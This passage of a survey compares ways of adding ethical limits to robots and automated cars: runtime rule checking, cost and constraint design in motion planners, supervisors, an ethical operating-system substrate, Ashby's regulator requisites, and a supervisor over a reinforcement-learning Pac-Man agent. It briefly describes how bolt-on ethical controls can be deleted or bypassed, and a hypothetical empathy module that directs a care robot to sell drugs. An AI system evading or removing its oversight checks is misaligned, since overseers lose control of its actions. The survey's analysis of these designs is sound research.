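The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, with a range of 63 to 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average. Most of the remaining time went to passing messages and updating the software around the rule model.

A person walking at normal speed covers about 10 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters for a robot that is about to offer encouragement. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about a metre in that time. The delay also excludes the time a real robot would need to recognise what the patient is doing and to carry out the response.

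To find out how the delay grows, the team generated 110 artificial rule sets of 10 to 60 rules. Each rule had 2 to 20 clauses, including the default. They ran 50 tests on each set, 5,500 in total. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for around half of the combinations, including 15 rules with 20 clauses each.

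Existing rule sets are much smaller. The largest one the team used for comparison is for a car and has 39 rules, averaging about 1.5 clauses each. Artificial rule sets of similar size took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate. Speed is therefore unlikely to limit this approach soon if rule sets stay small. They may grow, however, because Townsend and colleagues' method adds exceptions for as long as people keep finding problems.

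Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is hard in the worst case (coNP-complete). The proof covers general reasoning about the rules, when the values of the conditions may be unknown. SLEEC@run.time avoids most of this difficulty because the monitor supplies a value for every condition, so the model only has to evaluate each rule.

### The trial on a real robot

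The team also installed the system on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and tested the exercise rule. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the rule's conditions were met, used its screen to ask the user how to continue. This showed that the system can control a real robot's speech and display. The demonstration covered only one of the nine rules, and the team reports no error rates.

The prototype also could not enforce time limits, such as the one-minute rest before the next exercise. The rule model can represent these limits, but the software that carries out the tasks on ARI can't yet apply them. Several rules depend on timing. At mealtimes, for example, the robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient before it must alert the nurse.

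### Severe problems and ordinary safety

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise rule should not handle severe physical problems, which they leave to the robot's ordinary mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. If a patient collapses, the controller itself should respond.

This is sensible, because an emergency response shouldn't have to wait for an encouraging remark or depend on a wireless connection to another computer. But it also means that preventing the worst harm in a training session relies on ordinary safety design, which the 750 tests did not cover.

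The boundary between ethics and safety is inconsistent even within the nine rules. One has the robot give a patient with low glucose an approved snack and inform the nurse, and another has it alert the nurse if a patient in REM sleep at mealtime is at risk of hypoglycaemia. Calinescu and colleagues go further and include smoke alarms and falls in their SLEEC rules.

It might be more useful to draw the boundary according to whether values conflict. Deciding that an unconscious patient needs help requires no ethical rule, so ordinary safety design would cover that case. If a patient is lying on the floor, fully alert, and asks the robot not to call anyone, her safety conflicts with her autonomy. SLEEC rules would cover this case, because people have to decide in advance how long the robot should respect her wishes.

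Designers would still have to decide what counts as severe. If a patient stops after six repetitions with chest pain, the robot gets help immediately if its mission logic classes the pain as an emergency, but first encourages her to continue if it classes the pain as an ordinary physical problem. The emergency response would also need priority over the ethical layer, because obligations from SLEEC@run.time normally override the controller's planned tasks. Without that priority, the robot could interrupt a call for help to encourage the patient to finish her exercises.

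## Ethical limits inside a vehicle's motion planner and above it

A SLEEC rule gives a robot a set response to a particular event, but a car in traffic has to keep choosing its path and speed. Each choice affects how much room and time other people have and how much risk they face. Some researchers build ethical limits into the motion planner, the program that makes these choices. Others leave the planner largely as it is and add a supervisor that checks the result. Both groups have considered a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, so their approaches can be compared on the same case.

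### Costs and constraints

A motion planner compares trajectories, each of which describes where the car will be at every moment over the next few seconds. It gives each trajectory $T$ a cost $J(T)$ and picks the cheapest one that satisfies every hard constraint:

$$\min_{T} J(T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T\in\mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of trajectories that break no constraint. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a simple cost for steering along a desired path:

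$$J=C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}e(i)^2+C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the car's distance from the path at point $i$, and $\delta(j)$ is the steering angle at step $j$. A larger $C_2$ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes and lets a gain in one respect make up for a loss in another, and constraints to deontology, which treats some duties as binding whatever the other considerations. They make avoiding collisions a constraint, so that no gain in comfort can outweigh it. Engineers could instead give hitting a pedestrian a cost a million times that of turning the wheel sharply, but costs of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres.

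"Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles" rewrites Asimov's laws as three duties. The car must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first duty. It must not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break one of the first two. The duties refer to collisions because a car can classify objects much more easily than it can predict injuries. They also avoid a problem raised by the transport researcher Noah Goodall: a car that minimised expected injury might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which would penalise the more careful rider.

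Sometimes every available trajectory breaks a constraint, but the car must still follow one. The usual solution is a soft constraint, which the planner satisfies whenever possible because breaking it adds a very large penalty. Engineers can rank the duties that these constraints represent by giving them different penalties. The planner therefore treats each duty as absolute until two conflict, and then compares their penalties.

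### Is a solid line a duty or a cost?

Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collisions as constraints and the rules of the road as costs. They also consider making obedience to traffic law a fourth duty, ranked below the other three, but people routinely cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, and a car that refused to could hold up everyone behind it.

In one simulation, a car's lane was blocked. When both edges of the lane were hard constraints, the car stopped and became part of the obstruction. When there was a low penalty for crossing the lane divider, as in a passing zone, it overtook on the left. If the other lane was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested different design choices on a real vehicle, on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

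Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with Ford, he argues that an automated car should break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. It could cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing was coming the other way, but otherwise the line is again a constraint, and the car couldn't cross it just to save time. It also couldn't swerve into a third party who had done nothing wrong, even if that might cause less harm overall.

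### Dividing risk among road users

A constraint against collisions doesn't determine how much collision risk is acceptable or who should bear it. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) address this by calculating each trajectory's risk to each road user separately. The risk at any moment is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, and the planner uses the highest value along the trajectory.

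The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which the team estimated from US crash data using the masses and speeds of those involved and the angle and area of impact. Mass makes a big difference. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula gives the cyclist a change in velocity of about 94 percent of the relative speed. The model does not use age, gender or other personal characteristics.

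The planner then combines four terms into a risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it is lower when they share the risk more equally.
- $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- $J_R$ reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

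A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner can choose a trajectory above this limit only if no valid alternative exists. In the team's example, the car stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit.

The following made-up figures show how the first two terms work when both have a weight of 1.

| Trajectory | Risk to car's occupants | Risk to cyclist | $J_B$ | $J_E$ | Sum |
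|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Pass wide, using the oncoming lane | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Pass close, with added danger to the car | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

A planner that considered only the car's occupants would pass close to the cyclist. Adding the two terms makes it pass wide, which moves some of the risk to the car. But the third trajectory also scores better than the first, although it is worse for the occupants and no better for the cyclist, because raising the occupants' risk reduces the difference between the two. Giving the average risk more than twice the weight of the difference would prevent the third trajectory from scoring better.

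The responsibility term has a similar problem in the preprint. Geisslinger and colleagues intend it to make the planner give less weight to a responsible person's risk without ever favoring an increase in that risk. But the formula averages the risks in $J_B$ and sums them in $J_R$. With four road users, the risk to anyone whose responsibility exceeded 0.25 would have a negative combined weight, so increasing that risk would lower the sum of the two terms. Averaging the risks in both terms would fix this.

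### What the risk simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the principles equally and ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

The team compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly lower risks under the ethical planner. However, the total harm from simulated accidents to road users outside the car was similar under both planners. The team attributes the difference between the risk and harm results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulations therefore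 support the claim that the planner redistributes estimated risk, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents injuries.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner also needs to estimate how risky its actions appear to others. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have an accurate view of the gap, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. The paper objects that Geisslinger's planner treats risk as the same from both sides. This objection is fair regarding uncertainty, but Geisslinger's harm model does account for the greater injury a cyclist would suffer.

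Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk, the risk to others from their perspective, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average reduced the modelled risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The planner that considered only other people performed worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

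Their planner could also make the car more assertive. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the planner estimated that the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. But the team set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, whereas a real car would have to estimate what other drivers had noticed. The drivers in the scenario also did not react to the car.

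### Supervision by human reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) puts the ethical check above the planner. It draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

A path planner finds a route around obstacles, weighing length, smoothness, clearance and traffic rules. An optimising controller then works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow that route. Meanwhile, the supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each person involved.

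| Person | Reason | When the score falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obeying the lane rules | The car crosses the centre line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car is within 8 metres, and more so after 5 seconds in total at that distance |
| Driver | Saving time | The car has spent 10 seconds in total within 12 metres of the cyclist |

The scores fall exponentially. If the car is $d$ metres over the line, for example, the policymaker's score is $e^{-0.2d}$, which drops below 0.7 at about 1.8 metres. When any score is below 0.7, the supervisor triggers replanning. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle, but during replanning it can temporarily lower the penalty for entering it.

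The team simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, but the driver's fell almost to zero and the cyclist's also declined. With the supervisor, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the planner produced a path that briefly crossed into the other lane. The car reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores fell during the manoeuvre, but all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

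This shows that the supervisor can detect a problem and prompt a different plan, but not that crossing was the right response. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values. The simulation also covered only one simple encounter. On a real road, the decision would depend heavily on oncoming traffic and visibility ahead.

The scores can also fail to measure what people care about. The driver's reason is to save time, but the score measures time spent close to the cyclist. A car that slowly followed the cyclist from 13 metres behind would keep all three scores at 1 indefinitely.

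### Scoring four ways to pass

A supervisor could also compare the planner's alternatives before the car chooses one. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tested this on a seven-metre-wide road with double solid lines, no oncoming traffic and a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres per hour. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each trajectory received the score

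$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_iF_i(T),$$

where $F_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average score over the trajectory, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $B(w)$ is a factor that penalises unequal weights.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured overtaking with the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in weight could abruptly change which option scored highest.

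The success of the small gap shows a risk of using averages. A frightening pass may last only a moment, so it has little effect on the cyclist's average, even though the cyclist may care most about that moment. The exponential formula also never reaches zero. With the first study's 8-metre threshold, the distance part of the cyclist's score would still be 0.20 at the point of contact, so the planner underneath still needs a hard constraint against collisions.

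The balance factor $B(w)$ is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone by making every score zero if one person has no weight. But it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. It can show that the weights are unbalanced, but it can't change which trajectory ranks first unless it makes every score zero.

### The same cyclist under both placements

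Suppose the line is solid, the road ahead is clear, and the cyclist is slow but in no danger. The designs would handle this as follows.

| Design | Where the limit sits | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Line as a hard constraint | Planner | Stays behind |
| Line as a cost, as Gerdes and Thornton suggest | Planner | Crosses if the delay costs more than crossing |
| Gerdes's later rule | Planner | Stays behind, because crossing isn't needed to avoid a collision |
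| Risk distribution, as in Geisslinger and colleagues | Planner | Overtakes if the risk is acceptable and the total cost is lower |
| Supervision, as in Suryana and colleagues | Above the planner | Stays behind until a score drops below 0.7, then looks for a path across the line |

The published risk cost has no term for the line, so engineers would have to add one to make the planner account for it. The supervisor represents the line but depends on the planner to find a path across it. The decision that impatience can justify breaking the rule takes effect when the planner lowers the cost of the oncoming lane.

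A planner can make finer trade-offs because it compares many trajectories before the car moves and can weigh slightly more clearance against slightly more delay. But it may look only a short way ahead. The examples in Tolksdorf and colleagues' study predicted two seconds ahead, and overtaking a bicycle saves very little time over that period. The supervisor keeps a running total of waiting time, so it can respond to a delay that builds up slowly. Engineers could add the same total to a planner's cost function, so this difference comes more from the particular designs than from where the limit is placed.

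### When every option breaks a limit

Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can't stop in time. With soft constraints, the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total penalty. If the penalties follow Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, it would steer into a parked car to avoid the child. Geisslinger's planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level available. If none is fully valid, it ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. Both methods produce an answer as long as the planner has at least one trajectory to choose from.

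The supervisor has no equivalent method. Suryana and colleagues write the 0.7 thresholds as mathematical constraints but use them only to trigger replanning. The cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, so no car could overtake on a seven-metre-wide road without breaking that limit. Applied literally, the trigger would start another replan while the car was alongside the cyclist. A working version would need a rule for when to finish the manoeuvre. In an emergency, the car would still rely on the planner and controller to avoid a collision.

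### Who can inspect the limits

Gerdes and Thornton argue that costs and constraints allow programmers, regulators and road users to discuss a car's priorities openly. Geisslinger's team has published its code, so outsiders can examine every term. But the equality term shows that reading the weights isn't enough to predict how the planner will behave. According to the second study by Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise Geisslinger's planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* because it isn't transparent about how its designers chose the principles or how it resolves conflicts between them.

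Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply their scores to a car's planned trajectories before approving it for sale, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. This is an advantage of a separate component, because the same test could work on planners from different companies, including ones that learn from data. The regulator would still need access to the planned trajectories and a say in the formulas and weights. If the manufacturer chose them, it could give the driver's time enough weight to make a close pass score best.

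## Ethics as part of the operating system or of the whole regulator

An authority's approval of a car's supervisor before sale does little good if the owner can switch the supervisor off, or if software installed later can steer the car without going through it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, raise this objection to all ethical controls that sit on top of a robot's other software. They call such controls "dangerously brittle" and want engineers to build them into the operating system, which runs the robot's programs and gives them access to its sensors and motors. Mick Ashby (2020), in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, objects more broadly that ethical behaviour depends on the whole system, so making one level responsible for ethics isn't enough.

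### How other software gets past the check

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord begin with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening the lives of dying patients and hurting profits, so it installs another company's empathy module, COLT. The robots once had ethical controls based on formal logic, but because these controls were expensive, a financial collapse led to their removal.

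One patient has leukaemia and at most three months to live, and his six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. His robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects making and selling the drug as the right course of action and tells the robot to do it. The operating system still has a few simple checks, such as one against firing a loaded gun at a person, but none covers drug dealing.

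In a second example, terrorists steal a NATO robot that has excellent ethical controls above the operating system. They delete the controls and use the rest of the robot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare these controls to the speed limiters in some cars. Owners can disable the limiter by following instructions on the internet, and the car still drives perfectly well.

Their solution is an "ethical substrate" inside every robot operating system, between the sensors and motors on one side and all higher-level programs on the other. The substrate would have to approve every planned action, including actions proposed by modules added later. Ideally, it would also check each installation, update or removal of a module. The makers of an empathy module would then need no expertise in ethics.

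Arkin's bolt-on governor is in almost the same position as the substrate, but removing the substrate would mean replacing the software that operates the robot's hardware. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this would make the terrorists' "trivial re-engineering" impossible. The re-engineering would at least no longer be trivial. The substrate would still protect better against a careless hospital than against a determined thief, because a well-funded group could erase the operating system and install another.

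### Looking for contradictory duties

The substrate would use deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. In its simplest standard version, $Ob(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory. Something is impermissible if its opposite is obligatory, so $Im(p)$ is short for $Ob(\neg p)$, and it is optional if it is neither obligatory nor impermissible. Two principles are important here:

$$
\begin{aligned}
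&Ob(p)\rightarrow\neg Ob(\neg p)\\
&\text{if }\vdash p\rightarrow q,\text{ then }\vdash Ob(p)\rightarrow Ob(q)
\end{aligned}
$$

According to the first, nothing can be both obligatory and impermissible. The second makes it obligatory to do whatever a duty necessarily involves.

Each module would come with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, plus a description of what it can do and what information it has. The module could work in any way, even by "throwing darts at a wall". The substrate would combine these lists with the robot's own rules and its knowledge of the world. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, would then look for a contradiction.

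Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on a small version of their story, with the following statements:

- COLT requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
- The robot's own knowledge base states that caring for someone who needs money means giving them money, that the robot must have money to give it, that it can get money only by selling drugs or doing something legal, and that selling drugs is illegal.
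- The robot's designers forbid illegal acts.

Each module passes a check on its own, because COLT's list doesn't mention drugs and the other module has no duties. Running the theorem prover on all the statements together showed that the duty of care led to an illegal act. The tools for SLEEC rules also search for conflicts, but only among rules written for one robot, whereas the substrate would search across programs from companies that may not know of each other.

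Deciding what to do about a contradiction would be harder. The substrate could reject the new module or make the fewest changes that remove the contradiction. In the example, a single deletion would be enough, either of the record that the patient needs money or of the ban on illegal acts. Designers would therefore have to mark some rules as ones the repair must never change.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that standard deontic logic is too simple. It deals badly with duties that arise only after someone breaks another duty, such as the duty to call for help after injuring somebody. Their laboratory has developed richer logics that can represent knowledge, belief and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But reasoning in these logics is slower, and no program can always determine whether a set of statements this complex contains a contradiction. A substrate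 that must approve every action would need a rule for what to do when it runs out of time.

### What an operating system can know

An ordinary operating system can check whether a program has permission to open a file, because the permission is stored with the file. But a command to close a robot's gripper around a bottle has no label that gives its moral meaning. The motors might receive the same commands whether the robot is handing a patient his painkillers or selling him something illegal.

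The substrate would have to get this meaning from the modules' lists and the robot's knowledge base. The example works because "sell drug" is already a single item in the knowledge base, listed as illegal. It doesn't show how the substrate would infer drug dealing from a series of purchases and arm movements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that software might generate a module's lists automatically, and they point out that logic can describe any program. But a logical description of a neural network's calculations would not refer to drugs or patients unless somebody had connected the numbers to those things.

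In 2015, the proposal was still a design. The laboratory was adding ethical reasoning to an existing robot platform. The reasoning started with a fast, shallow check and moved on to slower methods if necessary. The platform used it only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so it did not meet the requirement that every action go through the substrate. The laboratory also had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots.

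Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want engineers to formally verify the substrate too. They were encouraged by proofs about the kernel, or core, of an ordinary operating system, but they expect a substrate to be much harder to verify, and very few people have the training. It might be more realistic to prove only that no program can reach the motors without going through the check. Such a proof would rule out bypassing even if the check were only a fixed list of forbidden actions. They therefore make a much stronger case for putting the check in the operating system than for putting sophisticated moral reasoning there.

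### Regulators and the nine requisites

Ashby's argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system within bounds, such as a thermostat that controls the temperature of a room. Ashby builds on two results from the work of his grandfather, the cybernetician Ross Ashby.

The law of requisite variety states that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of things that can go wrong. Suppose there are $D$ possible disturbances and $R$ possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below $D/R$. For example, a robot with three responses to twelve possible problems with a patient's medicine will produce at least four different outcomes across those problems, so it can't always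 produce the intended one.

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem shows only that the simplest regulator that does its job as well as possible always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is cold is a "model" in this sense, although it predicts nothing. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result "pretty neat" despite criticism of it.

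Mick Ashby adds seven conditions to these two and claims that the nine together are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective and ethical. The example below applies them to a robot that brings a woman her evening medicine at home.

| Requisite | What the medicine robot would need |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranked goals, such as giving the medicine on time before tidying the kitchen |
| Truth | Reliable information on whether she has already taken tonight's tablet, even if she misremembers |
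| Variety | Enough possible actions, such as reminding her, waiting or calling a nurse |
| Predictability | A model good enough to predict what a second tablet would do to her |
| Intelligence | A way to choose the best of the available actions |
| Influence | A voice she can hear and a working connection to the nurse |
| Ethics | Ranked rules that override its goals, such as never giving medicine without consent |
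| Integrity | Protection against tampering, and a safe mode if something breaks a rule |
| Transparency | A secure record that can prove afterwards that it followed the rules |

The first six make the robot effective, and the last three make it ethical. Ashby expects designers to leave out the last three unless someone insists on them, because they cost money and a robot can do its job without them.

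Ashby equates his predictability requisite with the good regulator theorem. But the requisite requires a model that can rank actions by their future effects, and the theorem doesn't prove that every good regulator must have one.

### A theorem or a definition

To prove that each requisite is necessary, Ashby asks readers to cover it on his diagram with a thumb and consider whether the remaining system could still be effective or ethical. He thinks the answers are "rather obvious". He also multiplies the first six requisites together in a formula for effectiveness, so effectiveness is close to zero if any one of them is. In the 2019 preprint of the paper, he concedes that this formula doesn't confirm the theorem, because he constructed it from the answers.

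It isn't obvious that a robot must be transparent to be ethical. Suppose the robot treats the woman well for a year and then a fault erases its records. Nobody could prove that it had behaved ethically, but it would still have done so. Ashby's "law of ethical transparency" makes transparency necessary by definition, because under it a system is truly ethical only if someone can prove afterwards that it followed the rules.

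Ashby argues that the nine requisites are sufficient because none of the systems he has considered needed anything else. If somebody found a missing requisite, he would add it to the list and make the claim again, so no counterexample could defeat the theorem. He also says that ethically adequate systems will sometimes break a rule, for instance because a faulty neural network mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. Meeting all nine requisites therefore doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour, even by his own standard.

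The list is better understood as a definition of an ethical regulator and a checklist for designing one. Reviewers answer 27 questions, asking for each requisite how the system could fail or be subverted, how they could improve it and whether it is adequate. Ashby argues that these questions would have exposed the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, where software relied on a single sensor and forced the nose down when the sensor failed. Two crashes killed 346 people. The questions do lead to that sensor, but Ashby asked them after the crashes, and an ordinary safety review should also ask what happens if a sensor fails.

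### A separate conscience after all

Ashby criticises the cybernetician Stafford Beer for assigning ethics to one level of his model of organisations, which Ashby says only delegates the problem. But in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, he describes a component that closely resembles an ethical layer. His robot has one regulator for its surroundings, a second that takes account of its own abilities, and a third that acts as its conscience and can veto the actions the other two select. On his website, *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*, he claims that this third regulator could be added to any robot, AI system or corporation.

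It first obtains a prediction of what the intended action $A$ would lead to:

$$A'=M_1(O_1(S),A)$$

Here $O_1(S)$ is what the robot observes about its surroundings, $M_1$ is its model of them, and $A'$ is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The third regulator compares $A'$ with its own model of acceptable behaviour and vetoes the action if $A'$ is unacceptable. The robot then has to make a new plan. The regulator can also veto inaction, which Arkin's governor can't do.

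The formula helps reconcile the two positions. The prediction comes from the robot's ordinary model and observations, so if the robot has miscounted the woman's tablets, the ethical layer will allow a second dose. The layer is useful only if the rest of the robot is good enough, which is why Ashby lists truth and predictability among his requisites. This dependence is a good reason to test the whole robot, but it doesn't show a separate layer is a mistake.

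### Leaving the dilemmas to lawmakers

Ashby uses "ethical" to mean acceptable in a particular society, and he equates an ethical regulator with a strictly law-abiding one. He sees "absolutely no need" for robots to resolve real ethical dilemmas, because lawmakers should resolve them in advance. If lawmakers decide that someone who can divert a runaway train must minimise the number of deaths, he thinks it would be trivial to turn that decision into a rule that machines can follow.

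Robots would receive these rules as ethics modules, similar to the drivers that let a computer use a printer. An official body would issue and digitally sign the modules. A robot that carried a gun and drove on roads would need valid modules for gun law and traffic law, or it would be unable to use the gun or drive. An earlier conference version of Ashby's paper gives the example of a car that crosses into India, where it might have to load rules that prioritize protecting a cow over a person. The manufacturer could be liable if the car failed to switch modules, and the module's provider might be liable if the module ranked the rules wrongly.

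This would leave difficult choices to people who answer to the public and make responsibility for mistakes clearer. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston, 2023) also argues that effective legal systems are the best way to make AI safe. Ashby accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey unjust laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, but regards this as a political problem that each society must solve for itself.

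Even if the laws were just, writing the rules would be hard. A rule to minimise deaths needs limits, or a hospital robot might kill a patient whose organs could save five others. The medicine robot's rule about consent is hard to apply if the woman is confused and refuses her tablet, because somebody has to judge whether she understands what she is refusing. The legal scholar Chesterman (2023) objects that the idea of encoding ethical principles in a form an AI system can interpret "misconceives the nature of ethics and of law". He is discussing Asimov's laws, which are only a few dozen words long. Ashby wants to encode whole bodies of law, which are much longer but would still need interpretation.

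Ashby claims only that following the law is enough in "all anticipated situations". In a footnote to their story, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that COLT could invent a new drug, just as addictive but not yet illegal. Ashby's third regulator would let the robot sell it because no rule forbids it.

A very general rule would cover more unforeseen cases, but it might require far too much of a robot. Ashby notes that Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm would in theory oblige a robot to try to end war and world hunger. In human legal systems, courts help deal with gaps because they can decide what a law means after something unexpected has happened. Lawmakers could likewise update the robots' modules once someone had reported the new drug, but by then the robot might already have sold it to patients.

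## Supervising behaviour that the robot has learned

Most of the controllers described so far follow plans, rules or cost functions that engineers wrote. If a robot with such a controller does something wrong, an engineer can look for the plan, rule or cost function that caused it. Many robots now learn their behaviour from experience or data, so there may be no written rule behind a particular action.

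One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. A delivery robot rewarded for speed might learn to squeeze past people in the corridor. Engineers would not find this habit written in any line of its code, and if the policy is a neural network, the habit would be spread across a very large number of weights. They could discover it by testing, but only if their tests included a crowded corridor.

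Designers could add a penalty for passing too close. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues object that penalties don't guarantee good behaviour or show why a policy complies. Designers would also have to retrain the policy whenever the rules changed. The group instead left the trained policy unchanged and put a supervisor in front of it.

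### Taking forbidden actions off the list

The group tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, where the main character moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each, but the group's "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts.

The learner estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The supervisor first removes every action that would break a norm. If $C(s)$ is the set of actions that remain, the learner takes

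$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in C(s)}Q(s,a).$$

The norm is about eating ghosts, but the program can only move in four directions or stop. The group therefore wrote rules that link moves to the norm. Under one rule, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the same square. Before each move, a theorem prover applies these rules to the current positions. The ghosts move at random, so the supervisor forbids any move that might end with Pac-Man eating one.

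The group ran 100 games under each set of norms, using a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

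The supervisor almost completely stopped a habit the policy had learned, without any retraining. The score fell because eating ghosts earns points, but Pac-Man won about as often as before.

### When every action breaks a norm

Pac-Man sometimes ends up in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Moving either way could mean eating a ghost, and so could standing still, which leaves $C(s)$ empty. The supervisor then gives each action a score,

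$$\text{score}=\text{norms complied with}-\text{norms violated},$$

and passes the highest-scoring actions to the learner. If several actions tie, the learner picks the one with the highest expected reward, so the game's points can decide which ghost Pac-Man eats. The supervisor also saves a report of the situation.

This score counts norms without weighting them by seriousness. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail, and it can either hit a person or leave its marked lane and enter a restricted room. Hitting the person breaks one norm and the other option breaks two, so a simple count could favour hitting the person. The aircraft agent that Dennis and colleagues designed would avoid this because it compares the most serious violations first.

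The reports also showed a violation that the supervisor could not have recognised in advance. Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, but it became scared on contact, and Pac-Man ate it. The group identified four places in the maze where compliance could be impossible and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. Violations then fell from 0.01 per game, or one ghost in 100 games, to zero, but a drop that small could easily have been luck.

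### Training with the supervisor

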